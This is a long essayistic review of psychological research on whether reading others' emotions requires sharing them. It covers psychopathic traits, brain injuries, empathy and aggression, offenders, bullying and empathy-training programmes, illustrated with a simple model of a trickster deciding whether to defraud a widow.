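If restraint can come from guilt or rules, the trickster might leave the widow's savings alone while feeling nothing for her. In the simple model, stealing them was worth 10 to him. Suppose he grew up with a horror of theft, and the guilt would subtract 12. Theft now scores −2, so he doesn't steal, though he still gives no weight to her suffering. But he doesn't think of selling an overpriced insurance policy as theft. Selling her one causes him no guilt and is worth 4 to him, so he does it. If he had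 cared enough about her suffering, he would have given up both schemes.

He might also have plenty of empathy and rob the widow anyway. If his daughter were ill and he couldn't afford her treatment, he might empty the widow's account to pay for it because he felt his daughter's pain so keenly.

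## Whether people can read emotions they do not share

The psychologist Elton McNeil had a friend called Dan, who was successful in the media and known for being great company. When Dan was at high school, his best friend died of leukaemia. Everybody else at the funeral was crying, and Dan realised that he felt nothing. That night he worked out that he wouldn't miss his parents if they died either, and went to sleep. Denham, who retells the story, adds that Dan could easily pass for a caring and trustworthy friend. Dan evidently knew that the other mourners were sad, and why, without feeling sad himself.

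If people like Dan read feelings as well as anyone else, someone can read a feeling without sharing it. Philosophers who think full understanding includes being moved would have to say that Dan doesn't really understand the mourners. If people like him turn out to be bad at reading feelings, that is some evidence for those philosophers' view. The popular account of psychopaths, that they read others perfectly and simply don't care, exaggerates how well they read others.

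### How well people with psychopathic traits do on tests

*Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023) pooled 42 studies with 7,463 participants. It included only tasks with right and wrong answers, so the results don't depend on how well people think they understand others. In some tasks, participants saw a photograph of a person's eyes and chose a word for what the person was feeling or thinking. In others, they had to notice that a character in a story had said something tactless, or work out what a character falsely believed.

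People with more psychopathic traits did slightly worse on the tasks (r = −.13), but these traits account for less than 2% of the variation in scores. If both measures follow a bell curve, someone in the top half for psychopathic traits has about a 46% chance of being in the top half on the tasks. Other reviews that Song and colleagues cite found much larger deficits in schizophrenia (r of about .5) and somewhat larger ones in depression and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder.

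The result was about the same for adults and children, and for clinicians' ratings and self-reports of psychopathic traits. It also held for tasks that met a stricter definition of theory of mind. It is less certain in prison, forensic and psychiatric samples. In those samples alone, r was −.11, with a confidence interval from −.24 to .02, so psychopathic traits may not be linked to a deficit in these groups.

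Most of the studies were also far too small to detect an effect of this size reliably, which takes about 390 participants. The typical study had roughly a one in five chance of finding it. Blair's 1996 experiment on theory of mind compared 25 psychopathic offenders with 25 others. The experiments Nichols relied on to argue that psychopaths' understanding is intact could easily have missed a deficit this small.

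The deficit was slightly larger for cold and manipulative traits (r = −.13) than for impulsive and antisocial ones (−.11). This weakly supports the idea that people who share others' emotions less also read them less well, though the gap is tiny. Song and colleagues also cite a 2022 review by Campos and colleagues, which concluded that different psychopathic traits go with different deficits in cognitive and affective empathy.

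People high in psychopathy are only slightly worse overall at reading emotions. If sharing a feeling were simply part of reading it, people who share so little should read very badly. The correlation corresponds to a d of about −0.25. If scores follow a bell curve, about 40% of people high in psychopathy read others better than the average person in a comparison group. But these averages don't show that the good readers in the psychopathic group also share little. A single person who did well on one measure and badly on the other would be stronger evidence than any number of group averages.

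### Callous, antisocial and egocentric people

"Psychopathy" covers several traits, and a person can have a lot of one and little of another. *Researchers map specific empathy blind spots found in psychopathic personalities* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study by Stephanie Goodhew and Mark Edwards of the Australian National University, *On the relationship between psychopathic traits and cognitive empathy, affective empathy, and empathic concern*. They gave questionnaires to 300 adults with an average age of about 20. They analyzed all three kinds of empathy together, so that a link with one kind wouldn't merely reflect its overlap with another.

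Callous people reported less affective empathy and less concern. Antisocial people, who tend to be aggressive and impulsive and to break rules, reported a deficit only in cognitive empathy. On the tasks that Song and colleagues reviewed, however, antisocial traits were linked to a slightly smaller deficit than cold and manipulative traits were, so the antisocial people's reports may partly reflect a low opinion of their own insight.

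Egocentric people reported less concern for others than other people did, but about the same ability to understand others and tendency to catch their feelings. This is awkward for Slote, who argues that nobody can fully share another person's distress without some wish to relieve it. He could reply that egocentric people share the distress only partly, and a questionnaire can't show whether he is right.

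The three kinds of empathy together accounted for 58% of the variation in callousness but only 8% of the variation in antisociality. The 58% is a little suspicious because people rated how cold they are towards others on the callousness questions and how warm they are on the empathy questions. Someone who admits to being cold on one set will probably admit it on the other.

Burghart and Mier (2022) acknowledge this problem in *No feelings for me, no feelings for you*, their review of 72 articles with 15,016 participants. They used only studies in which participants rated their own empathy on the Interpersonal Reactivity Index. People with more psychopathic traits reported less concern (r = −.29), less perspective taking (−.22) and less personal distress (−.14).

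Most of these studies also measured psychopathy by questionnaire. In a few, a clinician scored it on the Psychopathy Checklist, using background records as well as what the person said. The checklist groups its items into those on personality, such as lying and lack of remorse, and those on impulsive and antisocial behaviour. Scores on both groups were almost uncorrelated with self-reported concern (−.02 and .02), though with only six studies, the true values could plausibly be anywhere from −.29 to .29. Still, if the larger correlations reflected a real lack of concern, we would expect them to appear with clinicians' ratings too, unless psychopathic offenders overstate their concern for others, which is quite possible.

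The same review also covered alexithymia, the difficulty in identifying and describing one's own emotions that complicated the research on autism. People with more psychopathic traits reported more of it (r = .21). This might explain part of their difficulty with other people's feelings, since people who easily recognise their own emotions tend to be better at recognising other people's. Someone who is never sure what he feels at funerals, for example, has less to go on when working out what the mourners feel.

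But alexithymia, or trouble knowing one's own feelings, doesn't seem to explain coldness. One of the questionnaires separates primary psychopathy, which is cold and manipulative, from secondary psychopathy, which is anxious and impulsive. Alexithymia correlated more strongly with secondary psychopathy (r = .43, against .28 for primary), while concern for others had a stronger negative correlation with primary psychopathy (r = −.49, against −.23 for secondary).

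### Patients with brain injuries

If reading emotions and sharing them depend on different parts of the brain, an injury might remove one ability and leave the other. In 2009 Simone Shamay-Tsoory, Judith Aharon-Peretz and Daniella Perry compared patients with damage in two areas of the frontal lobes. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex reported reduced cognitive empathy and struggled with stories about what one person believed about another's beliefs. Patients with damage to the inferior frontal gyrus reported reduced emotional empathy.

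Neurologists call this a double dissociation. Each ability can fail while the other survives, so a difference in difficulty can't explain the pattern. If only one had ever failed alone, the other might simply have been easier and so more likely to survive any injury.

The patients with reduced emotional empathy could still follow stories about beliefs, but they were also worse at recognising emotions. So they could still read thoughts, but it isn't clear that they could still read feelings. Song and colleagues similarly cite brain injury studies to support a distinction between working out what people think and working out what they feel. Denham could welcome all of this, since she claims only that people need to share *feelings* to grasp them properly.

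The patients' empathy scores also have problems. They came from the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, a self-report questionnaire, and patients with brain injuries tend to under-report their deficits. The emotional empathy score combined concern with personal distress, so it can't show which of the two the injury had reduced, or whether the patients had stopped catching other people's feelings.

### When offenders try to empathise

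Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) asked whether people with psychopathy lack the ability to share feelings or merely don't use it. TherapyToronto's *Brain research shows psychopathic criminals do not lack empathy* describes how they scanned the brains of 18 people with psychopathy and a comparison group while showing them short films of one hand touching another in a loving, painful, rejecting or neutral way. The researchers first told participants to watch the clips as they would a favourite film. Then they showed the clips again and asked participants to try to empathise with one of the people in them. Finally, they touched the participants' own hands in similar ways to find out which parts of the brain responded when participants felt the touch themselves.

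When simply watching, the psychopathic offenders showed weaker responses than the comparison group in brain regions involved in having such experiences oneself. When the researchers asked them to empathise, their responses moved much closer to normal. A smaller study by Nathan Arbuckle and Matthew Shane (2017), which Burghart and Mier describe, found a similar effect in 22 offenders on parole who looked at pictures of people in pain. When they tried to feel more concern, activity increased in regions associated with affective empathy, including in those with high scores on the Psychopathy Checklist.

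People who have an ability but don't use it can look as if they lack it. Most people understand a nearby conversation in their own language without trying. Someone who learned the language at school may hear only noise until they decide to listen, and then follow it reasonably well. Someone who never learned it can't follow however hard they try. Meffert's results suggest that empathy in psychopathic offenders is more like the school learner's comprehension, in that it may not happen automatically but works reasonably well when they try.

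One possible explanation, which Burghart and Mier discuss, is that people with psychopathy have unusually narrow attention. They concentrate on whatever matters to their current goal and take in little else, so they register a victim's distress only if it is relevant to that goal. If so, the trickster would immediately notice the widow becoming suspicious, because that threatens his plan, but her grief over the money would affect him only if he chose to dwell on it.

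He has no particular reason to choose to empathise. In the simple model, score = G − wH, his w would be zero most of the time and would rise when he made the effort, but making it would cost him money. The nurse's w is above zero whether or not she is trying, so it can restrain her even when she would prefer not to think about the widow. An ability to share emotions might not protect a victim if it goes unused, even if it matters a great deal to a therapist.

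The result also fits well with Murdoch's view that seeing another person truly takes an effort of attention. She could say that the offenders began to understand the people in the films only when they paid proper attention. But no one measured whether they understood the films better the second time, and a person hardly needs to empathise to know that a blow to the hand hurts.

Instructions don't always work this well. *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking* (2013) reports brain scans of 121 imprisoned men as they imagined painful situations happening to themselves or to someone else. When they imagined another person in pain, men with higher scores on the personality items of the checklist showed weaker responses in the amygdala and the insula, a region involved in feeling pain and other bodily states. Burghart and Mier point out that psychopathic participants differed from the others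 only when they imagined someone else.

One way to reconcile these findings is that Meffert's participants, when asked to empathise, may have imagined that the hand in the film was their own. Thinking vividly about their own pain would produce a fairly normal response without requiring much thought of the other person or any concern for them. Nobody has shown that they did this, but it would make their improvement less encouraging.

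Among the most psychopathic men in the 2013 study, those with higher personality scores responded more strongly in the ventral striatum when they imagined others in pain. This region is active when people receive rewards, so the men may have enjoyed what they were imagining, which would be an example of affective dissonance. But the region also responds to other things, including surprising events, so a scan alone can't show that the men felt pleasure.

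### Two interpretations of the same answers

Nichols and Denham can both accept most of these findings. Nichols takes them to show understanding without care, while Denham takes them to show a shallow understanding that leaves out what suffering is like. She warns that tests based on verbal answers may not reveal what is missing. In several studies she cites, psychopaths gave the same answers as other people, but their bodies responded very differently.

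In *Reduced embodied simulation in psychopathy*, researchers scanned the brains of 11 imprisoned psychopaths and 18 healthy people while they processed faces, recognised emotions and worked out what others were feeling. The psychopaths did about as well overall as the healthy people, but they had less activity in a region specialised for faces and, when working out others' feelings, in the amygdala.

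Denham could say that the prisoners reached the right answers by rule, like the man who identifies a painted apple from a table of coordinates. Nichols could say that they understood the faces and that their low amygdala activity shows only that they didn't care. With 11 prisoners, the study might have been too small to detect a real difference in performance. Even a much bigger study of the same kind would not settle the disagreement, because both philosophers expect correct answers and weak emotional responses.

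The accounts disagree about which mistakes psychopaths should make. Denham's implies that they should have particular trouble recognising other people's fear, grief and pain, and much less trouble recognising beliefs and intentions. She points to their difficulty with fear and sadness, and to a study in which emotionally detached psychopaths were much worse than others at recognising when someone would feel shame, guilt or remorse.

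The pooled evidence doesn't show this pattern. Song and colleagues found nearly the same correlation for tasks about feelings (r = −.12) as for tasks about thoughts (r = −.15). An earlier review that they cite found that people with psychopathic traits have trouble recognising many facial expressions, not just fear or sadness. Denham can object that tasks about feelings include plenty of states, such as boredom and flirtation, that have nothing to do with suffering. That is fair, but her most important claim then depends on a small number of studies.

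Song and colleagues lean towards the view that psychopaths' understanding of others is shallow. They had expected manipulative people to need a good grasp of what others think, and were somewhat surprised to find a deficit there too. They suggest that psychopaths may rely on assumptions about their targets, or on crude flattery, without knowing what a particular target is thinking. On this account, the trickster takes flowers to the widow because lonely people usually like flowers. If she associated them with her husband's funeral, he might not notice his mistake.

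But understanding can be shallow in more than one way. A man who guesses wrongly about the flowers lacks information about the widow, and telling him about the funeral would help. Denham thinks the man would still be missing something even if he had all the information. A small deficit on a multiple-choice test is good evidence that someone lacks information, but it provides very little evidence about whether they lack anything else.

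### How impaired psychopaths are

Larsen (2020), in *Are psychopaths moral-psychologically impaired?*, questions the premise, accepted by many people on both sides, that psychopaths have almost no emotions. The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, whose 1941 book *The Mask of Sanity* shaped modern ideas of psychopathy, compared the psychopath to a colour-blind man who repeats the names of colours without knowing that he is missing anything. Larsen thinks short sight is a better comparison, because a short-sighted person can see everything other people see, but less sharply. People who can't process emotion tend to lose motivation and do very little, whereas psychopaths pursue what they want with some energy.

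Larsen also shows that the evidence for a serious moral impairment in psychopathic people is weak. A review of 23 studies with 4,376 participants found only small and unreliable differences between their moral judgments and other people's. In one experiment, 14 psychopaths, 23 other offenders and 35 members of the public considered moral dilemmas, and the psychopaths drew the same distinctions as the other two groups.

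Denham's best evidence was Blair's 1995 finding that psychopathic prisoners fail to distinguish harming people from breaking conventions. The experiment compared ten psychopaths with ten other prisoners. According to Larsen, Blair couldn't fully reproduce the result in two follow-up studies, and later studies by other researchers found that psychopaths can make the distinction. These results create a difficulty for Denham. By May 2019, the original paper had 1,723 citations, while the follow-ups had only 346 and 163.

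The failure to reproduce Blair's result also weakens Nichols's argument. If psychopaths judge harm much as other people do, they are poor evidence that moral judgment requires an emotional response they lack. But the failure weakens Denham's account more, because its appeal was that it predicted specific mistakes, and psychopaths don't reliably make the one Blair reported.

Larsen proposes that at least some psychopaths have all the usual emotions, but at a lower strength. Such a person would agree that murder is wrong, and that it is worse than shoplifting, but would feel less strongly about both than most people do. In the simple model, his w would be small instead of zero. This would explain why psychopaths differ so little from other people in studies where participants judge whether an act is right or wrong, since a weak feeling of disapproval is enough to give the right answer.

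To test this, Larsen suggests asking people *how* wrong an act is. But someone with weak emotions might still use the whole rating scale, giving murder ten out of ten because nothing seems worse to him. Larsen therefore suggests looking for the point at which people think a wrong is serious enough to be illegal. Most people would disapprove of someone who put blue dye in a friend's shampoo, but wouldn't want the police involved. If psychopathic people feel less strongly about wrongs, they should judge more of them to be wrong but not serious enough to be illegal.

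That point could depend on many things besides emotion, such as politics or experience of the police, so prisoners would need a comparison group with a similar history. Larsen adds that researchers would first have to find people whose emotions are all weak. People with the same score on the Psychopathy Checklist can differ considerably in their emotions, so a study that treats them as one group may miss the effect by averaging their results.

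### A test that could separate the interpretations

Larsen's test concerns moral judgment, but the trickster could understand the widow's loneliness without making any moral judgments. A better test of understanding could build on the empathic accuracy task, in which listeners turn a dial to track a storyteller's feelings. Researchers could choose people whose bodies respond weakly to others' distress, pay them for accuracy, and measure their heart rate and skin conductance as they listen.

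In some of the stories, the obvious guess should be wrong. A woman might be relieved at her husband's funeral, or a man might dread the promotion he has just won. Someone who relies on rules like "funerals make people sad" would do well on ordinary stories and badly on these. Everyone will find the unusual stories harder, so the study should test whether people with weak responses lose more accuracy on them than a comparison group does.

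If they did lose more, and kept losing it no matter how much the researchers paid, Denham's comparison with the rule book would look apt. If they tracked both kinds of story as well as anyone while their bodies stayed calm, they would be reading distress without sharing it, as Nichols expects. Denham could still say that they didn't know what the distress was like, but she could no longer point to any mistakes that resulted from not knowing.

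Alternatively, payment might raise both their accuracy and their bodily responses, which would suggest that they can share feelings but normally don't. This result would best support the view that understanding moves people, because it would mean that even callous people can't read distress closely without feeling some of it. The researchers would need to include happy stories at the same rate of pay, though, since the prospect of winning money can make anyone's heart beat faster.

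Payment also matters because it might change how well psychopathic people read emotions. Burghart and Mier suggest that psychopathic people's deficits in sharing emotions might disappear when empathy serves their own goals, and note that nobody had yet investigated this. The same could be true of deficits in reading emotions. The trickster stands to gain the widow's savings, but a participant in an ordinary experiment gains little by working out what a stranger in a photograph is feeling.

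## Whether people with more empathy do less harm

Therapists who treat violent offenders often try to make them more empathic, assuming that people who feel more for others will hurt them less. Psychiatrists seem to share this assumption, since they count a lack of empathy among the signs of most disorders that involve aggression. Vachon, Lynam and Johnson tested it in *The (non)relation between empathy and aggression* (2014) by pooling published and unpublished studies of adults. They found that people with more empathy were only slightly less aggressive.

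### Aggression in adults and young people

The 106 effect sizes came from students, criminals and members of the general public. The overall correlation was −.11, so differences in empathy accounted for about 1% of the variation in aggression. The link was somewhat stronger for verbal aggression (r = −.20) than for physical (−.12) or sexual aggression (−.09), but empathy still accounted for only 4% of the variation in verbal aggression.

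Vachon and colleagues found that differences between the studies had little effect on the weak result. They called the result surprising because so many treatments and diagnoses depend on the opposite assumption. They also warned that researchers had relied on a few questionnaires in which people described their own empathy.

Most of these questionnaires run from warmth to indifference, so someone who feels nothing when a stranger is frightened and someone who enjoys it can both get the lowest score. In the simple model, score = G − wH, that result could mean that w is zero or that it is negative. Vachon and Lynam's scale for affective dissonance separates the two cases. Vachon reports in *Development and validation of the affective and cognitive measure of empathy (ACME)* that the affective scales, and this one in particular, had moderate to strong associations with aggression in three groups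 of undergraduates. Part of the association may be trivial, because someone who admits to enjoying strangers' fear may be thinking of times when he caused it. Still, enjoying other people's suffering seems to be a better sign of aggression than failing to share it.

*Predicting youth aggression with empathy and callous unemotional traits* (Ritchie, Neufeld and colleagues, 2022) pooled 192 effect sizes from children and adolescents. Correlations between empathy and aggression ranged from −.06 to −.26, depending on the kinds of empathy and aggression, so empathy accounted for at most 7% of the variation in aggression. Callous-unemotional traits, which include a lack of guilt and shallow emotions as well as a lack of empathy, predicted aggression better, with correlations from .30 to .37. The lack of guilt may explain some of the improvement, as Prinz would expect. But a callousness score may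 also partly reflect how a child already treats people, and so include some of the aggression it is supposed to predict.

Empathy may matter more for planned aggression than for angry outbursts. In *Distinct profiles of reactive and proactive aggression in adolescents*, adolescents who used aggression to get what they wanted reported less cognitive and affective empathy, whereas lashing out when provoked had no significant link with either. A person in a rage may not be thinking about the victim. In *Normative Beliefs and Aggression*, participants who used more planned physical aggression tended to have less empathy (r = −.25), but those who used more planned relational aggression, such as spreading rumours or shutting someone out, tended to have slightly more (r = .20). Anger correlated more strongly than empathy with every kind of aggression in that study (r = .40 to .73).

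These findings come largely from self-reports. In *Is There Really a Relationship Between Empathy and Aggression?*, Gantiva (2021) instead measured bodily responses while showing pictures of social situations to 30 aggressive and 30 non-aggressive people. The two groups did not differ significantly in heart rate, sweating or the activity of the muscles used for frowning and smiling. The only difference was that the aggressive people scored lower on cognitive empathy. But a study of this size has slightly less than a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference (d = 0.5), so the aggressive people may still have shared others' feelings somewhat less.

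### Offenders

In 2004 the criminologists Darrick Jolliffe and David Farrington pooled 35 studies that compared offenders with other people, 21 of them on cognitive empathy and 14 on affective empathy. Offenders scored lower on both, but the gap was larger for cognitive empathy. Van Langen, Wissink and colleagues found the same pattern in 38 studies with 6,631 participants (*The relation between empathy and offending*, 2014). The gap was 0.43 standard deviations for cognitive empathy and 0.19 for affective empathy. If scores follow a bell curve, the average offender scored below about 67% of non-offenders on cognitive empathy and below about 58% on affective empathy.

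The affective gap is also less certain than the cognitive gap. Van Langen and colleagues found it statistically significant only when they assumed that the true gap was the same in every study. That assumption is hard to believe, because the studies used different questionnaires with men and women of different ages.

The offenders in these studies reported nearly as much feeling for others as non-offenders did, but noticeably less understanding of them. This doesn't fit well with the view that shared feeling restrains people. If that view were right, offenders should differ from others mainly in how much they feel, like the trickster who reads the widow well and isn't troubled by her loneliness.

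Social class and intelligence might explain much of the difference in empathy between offenders and others. Jolliffe and Farrington found that the difference disappeared when studies controlled for social class. Controlling for intelligence removed it for sex offenders and reduced it in studies of mixed groups. Someone with weak verbal skills may find it harder to work out another person's point of view, or to follow questions about it. This could produce a gap in cognitive empathy even if empathy had no effect on crime.

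Adjusting for social class, by comparing only people from similar backgrounds, can also hide part of a real effect of empathy. This would happen if growing up poor and under constant stress made some children less attentive to others' feelings, and that inattention made them more likely to offend.

Prison might also lower empathy. Inmates who show tenderness may be taken advantage of. Inmates also fill in the questionnaire after their arrest and trial, so their answers may not describe them as they were when they committed the crime. This could explain why offenders score lower in general, but it doesn't easily explain why the gap is larger for cognitive empathy, since prison seems more likely to make people feel less for others than to make them worse at understanding others' emotions.

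People who read others badly may also be easier to catch. The studies that van Langen and colleagues pooled counted only officially recorded offences. A fraudster who can tell when a victim is becoming suspicious may never get a criminal record, and such a study might even count him as a non-offender.

Low scores on the questionnaires may also reflect a lack of effort. People completing the Interpersonal Reactivity Index report whether they try to see everybody's side of a disagreement before deciding, and an impulsive man may truthfully say he doesn't, even if he could do it well. Part of the gap in cognitive empathy may therefore be a difference in patience.

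But a real deficit in reading people could lead to violence for reasons that have little to do with pity. Young people with serious behaviour problems often mistake neutral faces for hostile ones, and *Impact VR* describes how this can lead them to retaliate against someone who meant no harm. A boy who learned to read these faces correctly would get into fewer fights, even if he cared no more about the people he hit. In the simple model, his w would stay the same, but he would no longer think he had anything to gain by attacking.

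### Bullies and the children who stop them

Most of the offender studies rely on questionnaires, so they can't show whether offenders are unable to read people or merely don't try. Research on bullying is more helpful because it includes tests. *A Meta-Analytic Review on the Social–Emotional Intelligence Correlates* (Imuta, Song and colleagues, 2022) pooled 128 studies of 187,454 children and adolescents from 31 countries. The table shows how each ability or tendency correlates with being a bully, a follower who joins in or cheers the bully on, or a defender who tries to help the victim.

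| Role | Affective empathy (questionnaires) | Cognitive empathy (questionnaires) | Working out hidden feelings (tests) | Working out beliefs and intentions (tests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bully | −.18 | −.14 | −.04 | .00 |
| Follower | −.22 | −.11 | .07 | .08 |
| Defender | .26 | .18 | .26 | .24 |

Bullies and followers scored lower on the empathy questionnaires, but their test scores did not differ significantly from other children's. Imuta and colleagues classify both kinds of test as theory of mind, but working out a feeling that someone is hiding is also cognitive empathy. So bullies seemed to understand other children about as well as anyone, although they or their parents and teachers rated them as less understanding.

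Imuta and colleagues suggest that low scores on the questionnaires reflect a lack of interest in other people's feelings, not an inability to work them out. They admit they can't be sure, because every study of empathy used questionnaires and every study of theory of mind used tests, so the difference might come from the method rather than from what it measured. The average for bullies may also hide differences between skilled ringleaders and children who read others badly.

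Children's reports of their own bullying may exaggerate the link. The correlation between bullying and all these measures together was −.17 when children reported their own bullying, but only −.07 when their classmates reported it. Children who admit to bullying may also be more willing to admit to not caring. However, the difference between these correlations was no longer significant once Imuta and colleagues controlled for age and for which ability or tendency the studies measured.

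Defenders scored higher on every measure, including the tests. *The relation of empathy and defending in bullying* (2015) had already found correlations of .31 to .33 between empathy and defending across 20 studies. Defenders might need both to understand the victim and to feel for them. A girl who sees her classmates crowding round a boy in the playground has to notice that he isn't enjoying the joke, want to help him, and think of something to say that will make the others stop without turning them on her.

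Empathy is more closely linked to helping victims of bullying than to not bullying. This fits Batson's experiments, in which people who felt for Elaine, a woman they believed was getting electric shocks, were more willing to take the shocks for her. Many children who never bully anyone also do nothing when they see bullying, and refraining from bullying takes much less effort than stepping in.

### What the correlations could be hiding

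Bullying may reduce empathy as well as result from a lack of it. A boy who torments a classmate every day has good reason to stop thinking about how the classmate feels. Imuta and colleagues cite research suggesting that repeated bullying can worsen children's social and emotional difficulties. In their own results, the overall correlation with bullying strengthened from −.12 in elementary school to −.23 in high school, as it might if such effects accumulated. But they couldn't clearly separate the effect of age from other differences between the studies, and empathy may be harder to measure in younger children.

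Empathy may also prevent some aggression and cause other aggression. In Buffone and Poulin's experiment, students who felt for a distressed stranger gave her rival more hot sauce, which was the measure of aggression. Someone who shouts at a bully because he can't stand seeing the victim cry may score higher on verbal aggression. If empathy makes people gentler with most others but more aggressive toward anyone who hurts those others, its correlation with overall aggression could be close to zero even if both effects were large.

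Poor measurement would weaken the correlation further. If the errors in two questionnaires are unrelated, the correlation between them is roughly

observed r = true r × a × b

where a is the correlation between the empathy questionnaire and people's actual empathy, and b is the same for aggression. Suppose a is .5 and b is .7. A true correlation of −.31 would then appear as −.11, the figure that Vachon and colleagues found. Empathy would really account for about 10% of the variation in aggression, and the studies would show only 1%.

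This can't explain every weak result, though. Murphy and Lilienfeld found that people's ratings of their own cognitive empathy correlate at only about .10 with their performance on tests. If the tests measured ability perfectly, and a lack of ability were the only cause of bullying, the questionnaires would correlate at only about −.10 with bullying, yet Imuta and colleagues found −.14. Tests of understanding are imperfect, so the correlation could be somewhat stronger than −.10, but the children's test scores had almost no relation to bullying. The questionnaires must be measuring something besides skill at reading people, such as an interest in what others feel.

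### Whether raising empathy reduces harm

Researchers could avoid many of these problems by raising some people's empathy and seeing whether they do less harm. There is good evidence that training can raise measured empathy. In *The Efficacy of Empathy Training*, Teding van Berkhout and Malouff (2016) pooled 18 randomised trials with 1,018 participants and found a medium effect (g = 0.63). The effect was 0.51 after they adjusted for disappointing trials that were probably never published. It was larger on objective measures than on self-reports, so the trainees weren't just learning to describe themselves as empathic.

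But these trials measured empathy, not harm, and none followed people for longer than six months. Training also worked better on health professionals and university students than on others. A medical student who learns to notice when a patient is frightened probably already wanted to help, and the training lets her do it better. The same training wouldn't necessarily make a con artist more honest.

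Programmes for sex offenders have tried to prevent harm by increasing empathy. Offenders have read victims' accounts, written letters to their own victims and acted out their crimes playing the victim. Mann and Barnett, in *Victim Empathy Intervention With Sexual Offenders*, cite a survey in which between 87% and 95% of North American programmes worked on victim empathy. They argue that enthusiasm for this work far exceeds the evidence for it.

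In one review of three studies with 4,670 offenders, a lack of empathy for the victim had almost no relation to committing another sexual offence (r = .03). A later review reached much the same conclusion. But the measures were crude. Clinicians often just recorded whether an offender showed empathy or remorse, and some did so after treatment, when he could have learned which answers they wanted.

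In a more discouraging review of 58 studies of cognitive-behavioural therapy for offenders in general, the seven programmes that asked offenders to consider how their crimes had affected their victims reduced reoffending by less than the others did. With only seven such programmes, some other feature of them might have been responsible. Mann and Barnett also mention that therapists might unintentionally make offenders ashamed, and that ashamed people may find it harder to think about anyone else's pain. Such shame would be a form of personal distress.

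Offenders often value this work. In one prison study, 28 of 46 said it was the most helpful or enlightening part of their treatment, though some found it traumatising. It may have helped them, but men still in prison can't yet know whether it will stop them from reoffending.

The largest evaluation, *Impact evaluation of the prison-based Core Sex Offender Treatment Programme* (Mews, Di Bella and Purver, 2017), compared 2,562 men in England and Wales who had started the programme with 13,219 similar men who had not. The programme lasted about 180 hours and included victim-empathy exercises. Over an average of about eight years after release, 10.0% of the treated men committed another sexual offence, compared with 8.0% of the matched men.

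The men weren't randomly assigned to treatment. Mews and colleagues matched treated and untreated men on 87 factors but had no direct measure of deviant sexual interests, so the treated men might have been more dangerous to begin with. The programme also included much besides empathy, such as challenging the men's beliefs about their offences, so nobody can say which part failed. The prison service has since phased out the empathy exercises.

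A much smaller study, *Improving Negative Emotion Recognition in Young Offenders Reduces Subsequent Crime* (2015), had a more hopeful result. Hubble, Bowen and colleagues gave 24 boys in and around Cardiff about two hours of computer training in reading emotions from faces. The boys identified expressions, copied them in a mirror and described times when they had felt the same emotion. They became better at recognising fear, sadness and anger, while 26 untrained boys did not.

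Over the next six months both groups committed fewer crimes, but only the trained boys' crimes became significantly less serious. The trained boys had more room to improve, though, because their crimes were more serious at the start. On a scale from 1 to 8, the average severity of their crimes fell from 2.92 to 1.76, while the untrained boys' average fell from 2.24 to 1.57. Hubble and colleagues adjusted for the difference at the start, but they had chosen the groups partly by which boys were available for the extra sessions, and those boys may have been more reliable in other ways.

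If the training did work, it might have made the boys more sensitive to their victims' fear, as Blair would expect. It might also have taught them to notice when someone was getting angry and back off, or to stop seeing anger where there was none. Hubble and colleagues describe an experiment by Ian Penton-Voak and others in which researchers taught aggressive young people to see ambiguous faces as less angry, but did not try to make them feel sorry for anyone. The young people then reported less aggression over the next two weeks.

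Researchers have tested empathy lessons in large randomised school trials as part of KiVa, a Finnish anti-bullying programme. It teaches children to sympathise with victims and support them, so that bullies no longer gain status by impressing an audience. Bowes, Babu and colleagues tested KiVa in 118 British primary schools, with 11,111 pupils in the main analysis (*The effects and costs of an anti-bullying program (KiVa)*, 2024). After a year, the share of children who reported being bullied had fallen from 20.3% to 17.7% in KiVa schools, and from 21.6% to 20.7% in the others. Children in KiVa schools also reported more empathy for victims, but the share who admitted to bullying others did not differ between the two groups.

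The bullies may have stopped admitting to bullying, or they may have kept doing it while their classmates protected the victims better. *The Effectiveness of the KiVa Bullying Prevention Program in Wales, UK* describes an earlier trial in Finland that did find that fewer children reported bullying others. But Bowes and colleagues mention that some other trials found no effect. KiVa also changes what happens to bullies when teachers catch them, so even a clear success would not show that empathy was responsible.

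### What the four views can claim

Pearce and Denham could cite the offenders' lower cognitive empathy as a sign that people who do harm understand others' emotions less. But the bullies worked out hidden feelings about as well as other children, which counts against their view. Denham can reply that a child may name a feeling correctly without grasping what it is like, but that could also be true of the children who defended victims and did well on the same tests.

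The view that understanding others helps an agent pursue any goal fits the bullying results best. Skill at reading people did not distinguish bullies from others, and it was associated with defending victims, as one would expect if the skill helps those who already want to help. Even the benefits of teaching boys to read faces fit this view, because a boy who wants to avoid trouble can do so more easily if he can tell who is angry.

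Empathy leaves most of the variation in aggression unexplained. Those who think restraint comes from rules, reasons and other emotions can cite this, but it doesn't show that those things explain the rest. Alcohol, provocation and errors in the questionnaires could account for a good deal of it. The strong link between anger and aggression also complicates Prinz's view. He relies on anger to make people disapprove of wrongdoing, but the link suggests that anger often leads people to do wrong themselves.

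The findings on bullying, where affective empathy had the strongest link, modestly support the view that shared feeling restrains people. The weak correlations for aggression might also be consistent with this view, if people need only a certain amount of empathy to refrain from harm and most already have it. In the simple model, the trickster leaves the widow alone once w is above 4, so raising it from 5 to 10 would change nothing. A study of people who all had a w above 4 would find no link between empathy and cheating widows, even if empathy were the only thing stopping them.

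## What manipulative people do with their understanding of others

Many people suppose that manipulators are dangerous because they are expert at reading others. If so, manipulative people should do well on measures of cognitive empathy, and those among them who read others best should do the most harm. Psychologists have tested both predictions, but mostly by asking people to describe themselves, and manipulative people may not answer truthfully.

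### How well manipulative people read others

Most of this research concerns the Dark Triad, the name psychologists Delroy Paulhus and Kevin Williams gave three overlapping traits in 2002. People high in Machiavellianism are manipulative, calculating and cynical about human nature. People high in narcissism have an inflated view of themselves, feel entitled to special treatment and crave admiration. The third trait is psychopathy, at the milder levels found in the general population.

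*Cold hearts and dark minds* (Shukla and Upadhyay, 2025) pooled 14 studies with 5,328 participants, none of them patients. The table gives the average correlation between each trait and each kind of empathy.

| Trait | Cognitive empathy | Affective empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Narcissism | .06 (not significant) | −.13 |
| Machiavellianism | −.09 | −.29 |
| Psychopathy | −.23 | −.35 |

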